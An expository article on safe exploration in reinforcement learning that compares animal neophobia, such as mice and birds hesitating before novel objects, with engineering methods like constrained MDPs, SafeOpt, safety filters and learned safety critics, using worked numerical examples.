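# How animals explore new environments safely, and what reinforcement learning can borrow

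## Why trial and error is dangerous for a learner with one life

Safe exploration means gathering information about an environment while keeping serious harm rare or absent. Animals have to do this whenever they enter a new place, meet an unknown object or taste a food for the first time. Engineers face the same problem when they want a robot to learn from its own experience in the real world. It is difficult in both cases because the most direct way to find out whether something is dangerous is to go near it.

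A mouse that finds a strange object in a familiar arena cannot tell from a distance whether the object means food or might have a predator behind it. Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled 26 mice in this situation, treating novelty as a source of both reward and danger. A robot that knows nothing about its surroundings has the same problem. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful.

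### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner, called the agent, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the agent's current situation is its state. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which can be negative), and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state or action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it.

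Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total that the agent tries to maximise is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption about survival, in which the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.99, an agent would last about 100 steps on average. This interpretation is useful, but it keeps the chance of ending at 1% whatever the agent does, so it leaves out what matters most to an animal, which is that some actions are more dangerous than others.

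The agent does not know the values at the start. It estimates them, and it corrects each estimate with a prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what then happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent was in, r is the reward it then received, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it landed in. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a burrow entrance starts with a value of 0, going in brings a bite worth −10 and no later reward, and α is 0.2. The first bite gives an error of −10 and moves the estimate to −2. The second gives an error of −8 and moves it to −3.6. After five bites the estimate is only about −6.7. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but even with α = 1 the estimate can't change until the agent has been bitten once, and if that bite kills the agent, no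 update takes place.

### Exploration, exploitation and optimism

An agent that always picks the action with the highest current estimate is exploiting what it knows. But early estimates rest on a few lucky or unlucky samples. In a standard test with ten options of unknown average payoff, a purely greedy agent finds the best option in only about a third of runs. In the rest, its first samples of that option come out low and it never tries it again. So the agent also has to explore, taking actions that currently look worse in order to learn about them. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction ε of the time.

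Optimism under uncertainty is a more directed method, in which the agent treats untried options as promising. In the ten-option test the true averages scatter around 0, so a programmer can start every estimate at +5. Whatever the agent tries then gives less reward than expected, the estimate for that option drops, and some untried option looks best. The agent works through all ten options several times before it settles. R-MAX, a well-known algorithm, does something similar in larger problems. It gives any move the agent does not yet know well a bonus equal to the largest reward available. According to Shen and colleagues, RL research on novelty has mostly taken this optimistic approach, and far fewer models cover neophobia (avoidance of things because they are new).

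Optimism works well in a game or a simulator. It depends on the assumption that later gains can offset early mistakes, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, trace this assumption to a condition called ergodicity, which holds when the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. An agent in an ergodic world can recover from any mistake. The condition fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because it cannot recover on its own after a crash.

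Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The ordinary explorer, driven by a bonus for new information, soon got stuck in one and stopped learning. A cautious version, which had to keep a 98% chance of getting back to its starting point, reduced the uncertainty in its map by more than twice as much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) points out that ε-greedy, which explores by choosing at random, and R-MAX, which favours the unexplored, make no attempt to avoid states that could destroy or trap the agent.

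### The arithmetic of survival

If each novel trial carries a 1% chance of death, the chance of surviving n trials is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 trials, 50% after 69, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. If the risk εᵢ varies from trial to trial, the chance of survival is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), which shrinks toward zero as trials accumulate, as long as the risk never falls below some fixed positive level. To have a 95% chance of surviving 100 trials, a learner would have to reduce the risk per trial to about 1 in 2,000.

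Later gains cannot make up for early deaths. Out of a thousand learners, the 366 that survive their first hundred trials may have learned enough to raise the average reward of the whole group, but the 634 that died get none of that benefit.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 1% risk to a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot that takes the detour earns that much in 112 trips and can keep delivering. If a destroyed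 robot is counted as earning nothing on later trips, the detour has the higher expected total by the 23rd trip.

An agent that maximised the usual objective, expected total reward, would also choose the detour if it looked far enough ahead. The mistake in this example is to judge each trip separately. Baumann and colleagues give another example that is harder to fix, in which a player stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the stake, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Almost everyone ends up near zero, while a vanishingly small share of very rich players keeps the average high. RL normally maximises this average over many possible lives, but an animal has only one.

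Much RL research avoids the problem with resets, in which the simulator puts the agent back at the start after a failure. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens without them. They trained a simulated robot arm to move an object across a table and gradually brought the target closer to the edge, beyond which the object falls out of reach for good. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended this way rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. It was also zero in a matched task with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, even though the object left the table just as often. This control rules out the explanation that the task simply got harder near the edge.

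*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment a computer could simulate ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An incapacitated agent has lost every opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which for a capable agent in the real world implies losing most other abilities as well. An agent with this guarantee can never give up on any course of action, because one more attempt might always be the one that brings maximal reward forever. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions with a fixed chance of destroying it, and its chance of surviving all those attempts falls toward zero.

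The proof assumes that the true environment offers no such near-maximal reward forever, which seems reasonable. But the guarantee of optimal behaviour in every conceivable world is stronger than any mouse needs. A learner that starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely can decide at some point that another experiment is not worth it, and Cohen and colleagues regard that as sensible. Their theorem is probably best taken as an argument for dropping the guarantee, and it does not rule out learning without trying everything.

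### Danger, variance and two kinds of uncertainty

The word "risk" can mean danger or variance, and either can easily occur without the other. Danger is the chance of injury, death or irreversible damage. Variance is the spread in the size or timing of a reward, and this is what foraging researchers usually mean by risk. In RL, Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 definition, as recounted by García and Fernández, is closer to danger: the probability that a policy ends in an "error state", one that involves damage or injury. García and Fernández themselves call a state risky when it is too unlike anything in the agent's memory, which is closer to novelty.

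A bird choosing between a patch that always yields five seeds and a patch that yields none or ten with equal chance faces variance and no danger. Now add a patch that yields six seeds on every visit, with a hawk that kills on one visit in a thousand. The seeds do not vary at all, and half the birds that feed there will be dead within about 700 visits. An agent that had learned only to avoid variable rewards would go straight to the hawk. (The two can meet, of course: a run of empty patches may starve a small bird.)

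A learner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing which world it is in, and more data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, so it remains however much the learner knows. For example, *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, by Mahajan and colleagues, uses a simulated maze in which 10% of moves go astray even for an agent that knows the maze perfectly.

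An animal's chance of survival depends heavily on which kind of uncertainty it faces. Suppose an unknown berry has a 1% chance of being deadly. If berries of that species are either all deadly or all harmless, an animal that survives the first can safely eat the rest, so 99% of animals are alive after eating a hundred. If instead each berry independently has a 1% chance of being deadly, 37% are alive. Eating one berry from each of a hundred species, each with its own 1% chance of being deadly, also leaves 37% alive if nothing learned about one species carries over to the next. Fear of a particular thing should therefore fade with harmless experience when the uncertainty is epistemic, but much less when the danger is random. Harmless experience with one thing is also weak evidence about another that does not resemble it.

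Confusing the two kinds can be fatal. Suppose an agent can drop into a pit whose exit is either always open or always blocked, each with probability one half. An agent that averages the two possibilities into a single model treats the exit as opening on half of all tries, and calculates that ten tries will get it out with about 99.9% probability. Its real chance is 50%, however often it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a formal example of this kind, and in their Mars simulation a safety rule based on the averaged model did as badly as no safety rule.

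### What a solution has to supply

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a minimal case called "Heaven or Hell". The learner chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell them apart in advance or reverse its choice, so no learning method does better than guessing.

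A learner therefore needs some starting expectation (a prior) or outside help. Plaut and colleagues let their agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen and colleagues (2022) study single-life RL, in which the agent gets one long trial with no resets and no human intervention. They give the agent data from earlier experience. Animals can inherit expectations or learn them from others. In the model that Shen and colleagues fitted to their mice, the animals differ in how much hazard they expect before they have touched the object.

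The learner then has to test its guess without risking too much harm. Liaw and Plaut analyse an agent that on each round either acts or abstains, where acting can bring unlimited losses and abstaining brings zero. They prove that an agent which always acts on the first round, however strange the situation, can face an infinite expected loss compared with the best choice. They also prove that if every situation lies far from anything familiar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee that its average loss compared with the best choice will shrink towards zero. The remaining option is to work outwards from the familiar, assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter this way. The pilot barely lifts it off, puts it straight back down, repeats this a few times, and stays low enough that shutting it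 down would still land it safely. The mice seem to use the same approach when they make short visits to the object and retreat.

A learner should also retain what it learns about harm. Standard RL adds reward and punishment into one number, so the reward from a good meal can cancel the punishment from a bite. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this approach fails when damage can build up until no later reward can undo it. They point out that the brain has a separate system for learning fear, and suggest that a separate memory for punishment makes exploration safer, though less efficient if the memory's influence stays too strong.

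Finally, the learner needs a reason to approach at all. With a pessimistic prior, careful sampling and an excellent memory for harm, it could survive for quite a while by never leaving its nest, but it would learn nothing there. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a learner that abstains never finds out what acting would have brought. Shen and colleagues therefore give their simulated mice an intrinsic reward, one the learner generates for itself, for investigating the object. Without it, a simulated mouse that went to look would get only a penalty for travelling and a chance of death.

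## How engineers make reinforcement learning explore safely

Most engineering methods for safe exploration still maximise reward but add a limit on harm. They differ in what the designer has to know beforehand, and in whether the limit holds during learning or only for the final policy. The second difference matters more for an agent that can't be replaced, because a crash during training could destroy it before it learns a safe policy.

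### Limits on expected cost

The most widely used framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an RL problem, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which the agent receives whenever something undesirable happens. The agent then has to solve

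maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to earn in an episode (one run from start to reset), J_c(π) is the total cost, or harm, it is expected to incur, and d is the limit on that cost. Reward and harm are now counted separately, so the reward from a good meal can't offset a bite that would take the agent over its limit.

The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) while the algorithm adjusts λ after each batch of episodes:

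λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Ĉ is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the first batch costs 65 per episode, λ rises to 0.4, and each unit of cost now cancels 0.4 units of reward. If the next batch also costs 65, λ rises to 0.8. λ keeps rising while the average cost is above 25 and falls when the cost is below 25.

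This method needs no model of the world and no safe place to start, which probably explains much of its popularity. But the penalty for harm starts at zero and rises only after the agent has done too much harm, so any safety the method provides comes at the end of training.

Two well-known refinements try to limit harm during training. Stooke and colleagues (2020) observed that the penalty for harm tends to overshoot because it responds only to the accumulated harm above the limit. They made it also respond to the current excess and its trend, as an industrial controller would. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, predicts how each change to the policy will affect the amount of harm and adjusts any change that would break the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO guarantees that no single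 update exceeds the limit by more than a small error term.

That guarantee doesn't help much if the agent starts with a random policy that is already over the limit. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with extra obstacles added. CPO needed about 1.5 million steps to get under the limit, or about 1,500 episodes at Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps per episode. The paper's own method, CERL, was the only one in the comparison that stayed within the limit throughout. It learns a model of the environment as it goes and avoids getting close to the limit.

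Even a limit that holds from the first episode may allow a lot of harm, because it applies to the average cost. Suppose the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets d to 0.01. An agent can respect this limit for 10,000 episodes and still cause about 100 catastrophes. To expect no more than one, the designer would have to lower d to 0.0001. But then it would be hard to check whether the agent was complying, because it would take about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The penalty weight λ would also stay at zero until the first catastrophe.

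The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A limit of 25 allows a cost of 25 in every episode, but it also allows a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Some methods therefore limit the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of exactly zero wherever a cost stands for a wrecked robot or a car accident, because any positive limit accepts an arbitrary level of risk. It also reports that existing methods need some violations to learn at all, with the number ranging from around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to around 10 on a task where a robot pushes a block and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit.

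### Violations during training

For several years the standard test of these methods has been *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. Its simulated robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this benchmark limits the total cost over an episode rather than requiring the robot to survive each step. In many of the tasks a robot can enter a hazard, incur some cost and continue, so the costs are more like minor injuries than deaths.

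*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on a faster simulator. It tested seven safe RL methods, plus one that ignored cost, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations in all. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The method that ignored cost ended within the limit on 12% of the combinations. The plain Lagrangian method did so on 96% but seldom earned much reward. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent violates the limit, ended within the limit on 71% and earned the highest reward of any safe policy on 8 of the 24 combinations.

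These figures describe the finished policies. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods went over the limit during training. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess averaged more than 25 over the whole of training, which is larger than the limit itself. The refined penalty rule of Stooke and colleagues had a smaller excess than the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either went over. All four methods clearly broke the limit on two navigation tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

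*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) found that benchmark metrics either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. It proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive steps that incur a safety cost, which would distinguish an agent that touches a hazard and backs off from one that stays in it. It also warns that in tasks where a fall ends the episode, an agent can keep its total cost low by falling early.

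Recent theorems cover safety during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs stays within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it runs only to find out which changes help. The algorithm adds a penalty that grows without bound as the policy nears a limit, and it keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of a conservative estimate of the remaining safety margin. The penalty is defined only inside the limits, so the agent has to start there. The failure probability δ for each update adds up over the run. After T updates the guarantee holds with probability 1 − Tδ, so 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires a δ of 1 in 20,000.

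*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy is safe after an initial estimation phase. During that phase, the agent may violate its limits by a bounded amount in each episode, and the bound on the phase's length grows with the square of the number of states. This is an advance for systems that can absorb some early harm, such as a recommendation service, but it would not protect an animal or a lone rover that might not survive its first violation.

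### Expanding a safe region

SafeOpt avoids the early violations by trying only options it has already certified as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries, where nobody knows in advance which patterns will help and which will hurt. SafeOpt relies on similar patterns having similar effects.

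It expresses this assumption with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested option a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near options that the algorithm has tested and large far away from them. In its simplest form, the safety rule is to try option x only if

μ(x) − kσ(x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable score and k sets the degree of caution. This is the reverse of optimism under uncertainty, which favours options with a high μ + kσ.

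Take four stimulation settings in a row, each with a comfort score that must not fall below 3, and let k be 2. Before any test, the model predicts a score of 0 for every setting with a standard deviation of 5. The pessimistic estimate is therefore −10 everywhere, and the algorithm may not try anything. A clinician has to supply a setting already known to be safe. Suppose this is setting 1, and the patient gives it a score of 10. If neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.88, settings two apart 0.61 and settings three apart 0.32, and if the scores contain no noise, the model gives these estimates:

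| Setting | Predicted score | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate after testing setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 9 (tested) |
| 3 | 6.1 | −1.9 | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −6.2 | 12.7 | −3.1 |

Setting 2 has a standard deviation of 2.35, so its pessimistic estimate is 8.8 − 4.7 = 4.1 and the algorithm can try it. The algorithm can't yet try setting 3, although that setting's predicted score is twice the threshold. An optimistic algorithm would try setting 3 immediately, because it has the highest optimistic estimate. If setting 2 scores 9, the standard deviation for setting 3 falls from about 4 to about 1.5, its pessimistic estimate rises to 3.4, and it becomes available. Setting 4 remains unavailable until the algorithm has tested setting 3.

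The original algorithm certifies options slightly differently. It takes the pessimistic estimate for an option already in the safe set and subtracts the most that the score could change over the distance to the new one. It then considers the certified options that might be the best and those whose results might let it certify more options (the "expanders"), and tests whichever is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test stays above the threshold and the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal option among those it can reach safely. It never reaches a better option that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

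SafeOpt is designed for problems where any option can follow any other. A rover has to travel between places, and it might reach a safe spot that it can't leave. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent visits a state only if the state's pessimistic estimate clears the threshold, the agent can reach it from the current safe region, and the agent can get back to that region through states that are also certified as safe. The last condition is called returnability.

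The test of SafeMDP used real terrain data from Mars, divided into squares one metre across. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited climbs to 25 degrees, a rise of about 0.47 m per square. A step down of 0.6 m meets this rule, but the same step back up doesn't. SafeMDP therefore rules out the descent unless it has already certified another route out as safe.

SafeMDP covered more than 80% of the area it could safely reach in 525 measurements and stayed out of a crater that the rover could not have left. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that kept both conditions without looking for expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

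So the guarantee holds during learning, which is what a learner with one life needs. It also rests on strong assumptions. SafeMDP has to know in advance where each action leads, and both algorithms need a bound on how sharply the unknown function can vary (technically, a bound on its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The safety proofs use this bound, B, to set the degree of caution:

k² = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

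Here t is the number of measurements, δ is the accepted probability of failure and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. With ten measurements, a δ of 5% and a γ of 1, k is more than 200 standard deviations, so almost nothing new would count as safe. Turchetta and colleagues set k to about 1.4 in their experiment because they aimed for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. They also tuned the model's other settings to the terrain.

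*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that this is a serious problem. Nobody seems to know how to derive a valid bound B from reasonable prior knowledge. A bound that is too low easily leads to violations, and one that is far too high stops the exploration altogether. Engineers can't tune it by trial and error if the trials themselves have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms which depend on such a bound can't at present be guaranteed safe in practice, and favours a variant, LosBO, which instead needs a limit on the function's steepness and another on the measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the steepness is about as hard to estimate. It estimates the original bound from the data instead, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.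 Estimating the bound seems more promising, since the designer has to supply one less number, but a few samples from a small safe region can reveal little about how the function behaves elsewhere unless one assumes that it behaves similarly there.

### How people explore under a safety threshold

People's choices in the same kind of problem are partly similar to SafeOpt's. In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) asked 61 people to find high values of an unknown function by choosing among 21 inputs, up to ten times per round. Each round started with one input known to be safe. The round ended if an output fell below a red line, and on average half of the inputs gave outputs below it.

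The participants scored better than chance and lasted longer than random choosers would have. Schulz and colleagues then worked out which inputs SafeOpt would have classed as safe, as possible best options or as expanders, and measured how well each label predicted people's choices. With the other labels held fixed, the odds that a person would choose an input were about 4.8 times higher if it was in the safe set, about 5.6 times higher if it was a possible best option, and only about 1.1 times higher if it was an expander. The best simple description of their behaviour was that they checked whether an input was safe, then picked the best of the safe ones.

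A second experiment gave 62 people a harder version, with a grid of 441 inputs and a threshold in only half the rounds. Being in the safe set raised an input's odds of being chosen about eightfold in those rounds, and almost fourfold in the rest, where low outputs had no special consequence. People stayed near the starting point, and hardly anyone tried to expand the safe set. They scored better than chance but did not survive for more trials than random choosers.

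People in these experiments therefore showed caution similar to SafeOpt's, but they did not try to enlarge the safe region as SafeOpt does. The task may explain this. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people had too few trials, ten at most, to benefit much from exploring new territory, and that they may simply have feared the threshold. The stakes were also tiny, since a failed round lost people only part of a bonus of at most one dollar. *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a longer follow-up, again found that a Gaussian process model described people's choices well when they had to avoid low rewards.

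### Overriding unsafe actions

Another approach leaves the agent's learning unrestricted, but a separate component checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe. Engineers usually call this component a shield when it works from a list of permitted actions in each state, and a safety filter when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes the general rule as choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. The paper compares this to response inhibition in humans, the ability to hold back a habitual response in favour of a better one.

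The hard part is deciding which actions are safe. An action that does no harm now may make harm unavoidable later, as when a car is going too fast to stop before a wall. A control barrier function deals with this by measuring the remaining safety margin and restricting how quickly it may shrink. If b is the margin, a common condition is

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) b(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. Take a slow robot 2 m from a cliff edge, with α = 0.2. It may move at most 0.4 m closer on the next step, then at most 0.32 m, then at most 0.26 m. It can get as near to the edge as it likes, but it never goes over.

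This protection works from the first step of learning. But the filter has to predict where each action will lead, so engineers must supply a model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model leaves out ice on the ground, and a move of 0.4 m becomes a slide of 2.5 m, the filter will approve the move that takes the robot over the cliff. Barrier functions are practical when the equations of motion are known and fairly simple. Predictive filters handle more complicated systems by planning a safe way out before each action, which takes a lot of computation.

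Lederer and colleagues handle an uncertain model by assuming that the designer can assign a probability to each candidate model. They train a backup policy solely for safety. At each step, their filter has a probability of at least 1 − δ of keeping the agent within a region where that policy can protect it. A larger safety margin and a heavier weighting of bad outcomes both make δ smaller. The guarantee weakens with more steps. If δ is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed chance of staying in the region for 1,000 steps is only 37%.

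*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) compares its method, JointSAC, with safety filters, two Lagrangian methods and a method that corrects each policy update. The tests were simulated running tasks in which an adversary pushed the robots to make them break their limits or fail. JointSAC's training stabilized with episode costs close to zero. That is a good result under attack, but it would not be enough if each unit of cost were a death.

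### Learned safety critics and recovery policies

If nobody can write down a model, the agent can learn to predict danger from data. A safety critic estimates how much harm will follow if the agent takes a given action now. It learns like an ordinary value estimate, by correcting its prediction errors, but it predicts harm instead of reward. When the predicted harm is too high, a second policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. In García and Fernández's system, the designer provides this second policy, a safe but mediocre controller. The agent makes small random changes to what the controller would do, keeps the improvements, and hands back control as soon as it enters a state too far from any it remembers.

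A critic that starts with no data can't predict harm until some has occurred. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) therefore trains its critic on records of earlier violations before the agent starts the task. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide freely with a moving obstacle in a small practice grid and trained a classifier to recognise states from which a collision could follow within two steps. In new and larger grids, the agent explored at random until the classifier flagged such a state, then followed a fixed rule to move out of the obstacle's way or stand still. It had far fewer collisions than an agent without the classifier. The method doesn't guarantee safety, however, and the classifier was right about 92% of the time in an environment with one obstacle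 that moved up and down.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned critic with a proof. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. It also trains several neural networks to predict what the environment will do, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The critic predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the cautious policy, adding a penalty wherever the networks disagree. At each step, SOOPER adds this prediction to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

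For example, ignoring discounting, an agent with a budget of 25 and a cost of 10 so far may take an action with a predicted further cost of 12, but not one with a predicted further cost of 17. Most of the riskier exploration happens inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. An episode in the model ends whenever the cautious policy would have had to step in, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned. This encourages the agent to look for behaviour that is better than the cautious policy and doesn't trigger it. An intrinsic reward for visiting states where the networks disagree keeps the agent learning, and as it learns more, it can go further before the cautious policy takes over.

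Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. In simulation, they compared it with three other methods on five tasks, starting every method from the same cautious policy and then changing the physics. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task throughout training. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

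This is probably the strongest evidence so far that an agent can improve a great deal on a physical machine without causing damage early on. The proof still depends on a limit on average cost, a starting policy that is safe, and a known bound on how complex the environment's behaviour can be. SafeOpt needs the same kind of bound, which its critics say nobody can supply.

### What the designer still has to supply

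All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what counts as harm. Tomilin and colleagues built tasks with five kinds of harm: touching a hazard, going too fast, rising too high, putting a forbidden limb on the ground and leaving a permitted area. The simulator calculates each one exactly at every step, but a real robot needs a sensor for each. If the designer never thought of a danger, no constraint covers it, and the agent can satisfy every constraint while walking into it. SafeOpt has this problem too, because its threshold applies only to the quantity it measures, and a comfort score, for example, would not reveal slow nerve damage.

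The designer also has to provide a safe starting point. For SafeOpt and SafeMDP this is a set of options or states, and for SOOPER it is a policy. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless without a safe starting location. Entezami and colleagues say their method has the advantage of not needing one, but they replace it with a practice environment where collisions do no damage and the dynamics are the same as in the real environment. Lagrangian methods need neither, but without that knowledge the agent commits violations.

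These methods also need some knowledge of how the world behaves beyond what the agent has already seen. A filter uses a model of the dynamics, while SafeOpt assumes a limit on how quickly effects change between similar options. If that assumption is wrong, the proofs no longer apply, and the agent may get no warning before the first accident.

Most of these methods also rely on resets. SOOPER's race car returned to a starting position after each attempt, and SOOPER's proof assumes that such resets are possible. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets among the problems they have not solved.

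## Neophobia: when animals hold back from new things

Neophobia is avoiding something, or hesitating to approach it, because it is new. It protects an animal from dangers it has not yet learned about, whereas engineered agents mostly rely on a designer for that protection. According to *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, a study of guppies, a neophobic fish avoids the risks of learning about predators from experience, but it may also swim away from new food, and it has less time for courtship or defending a territory.

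### Measuring hesitation

The usual test pairs a strange object with familiar food. A researcher times how long the animal takes to touch the food, then subtracts the time it takes when the food is presented alone. If a sparrow normally reaches its dish in 20 seconds but takes 200 with a strange object beside it, the extra delay is 180 seconds. The subtraction helps separate fear of the object from a lack of appetite, since a bird that has just eaten will probably be slow both times.

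Other tests use unfamiliar food, unfamiliar places or possible signs of a predator. A common design for testing responses to new places, described in *Patterns of predator neophobia* (Crane and Ferrari, 2017), removes a barrier in a small arena so that the animal can move from familiar compartments into empty, unfamiliar ones. Tests of predator neophobia use unfamiliar odours or objects that could signal a predator. *Fear of the new?* (Szabo and Ringler, 2022) found that geckos hesitated to attack novel prey, to feed near objects and to enter a novel space.

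Some tests measure more than an animal's response to newness. The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Many animals fear heights from birth, so an animal that stays in the walled arms may be reacting to the drop.

### The ManyBirds study

*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far, in which 1,439 birds of 136 species took the object test. The project, called ManyBirds, had 129 collaborators in 24 countries, who worked in laboratories, zoos and the wild. Each bird had one trial with familiar food alone and one with a new object 10 to 20 cm from the food, usually on separate days within 48 hours of each other. The order varied between birds.

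The objects combined several materials and four bright colours, and were a third to a half of the bird's size. None had eye-like parts, which might have suggested a predator. Where possible, the researchers repeated the pair of trials about two weeks later with a different object, for up to three rounds. In the first round, 65% of the birds touched the food beside the object. In the second, which included fewer than half as many birds, 75% did.

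Miller and colleagues then estimated how various features of a species or of the test changed the extra delay, allowing for how closely the species are related:

| Comparison | Change in extra delay | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more type of food in the diet | 62 s shorter | 13 to 109 s shorter |
| Resident species instead of migratory | 136 s shorter | 6 to 275 s shorter |
| One more type of habitat | 4 s shorter | 42 s shorter to 39 s longer |
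| Species that thrives in human-modified habitats | 97 s longer | 12 s shorter to 211 s longer |
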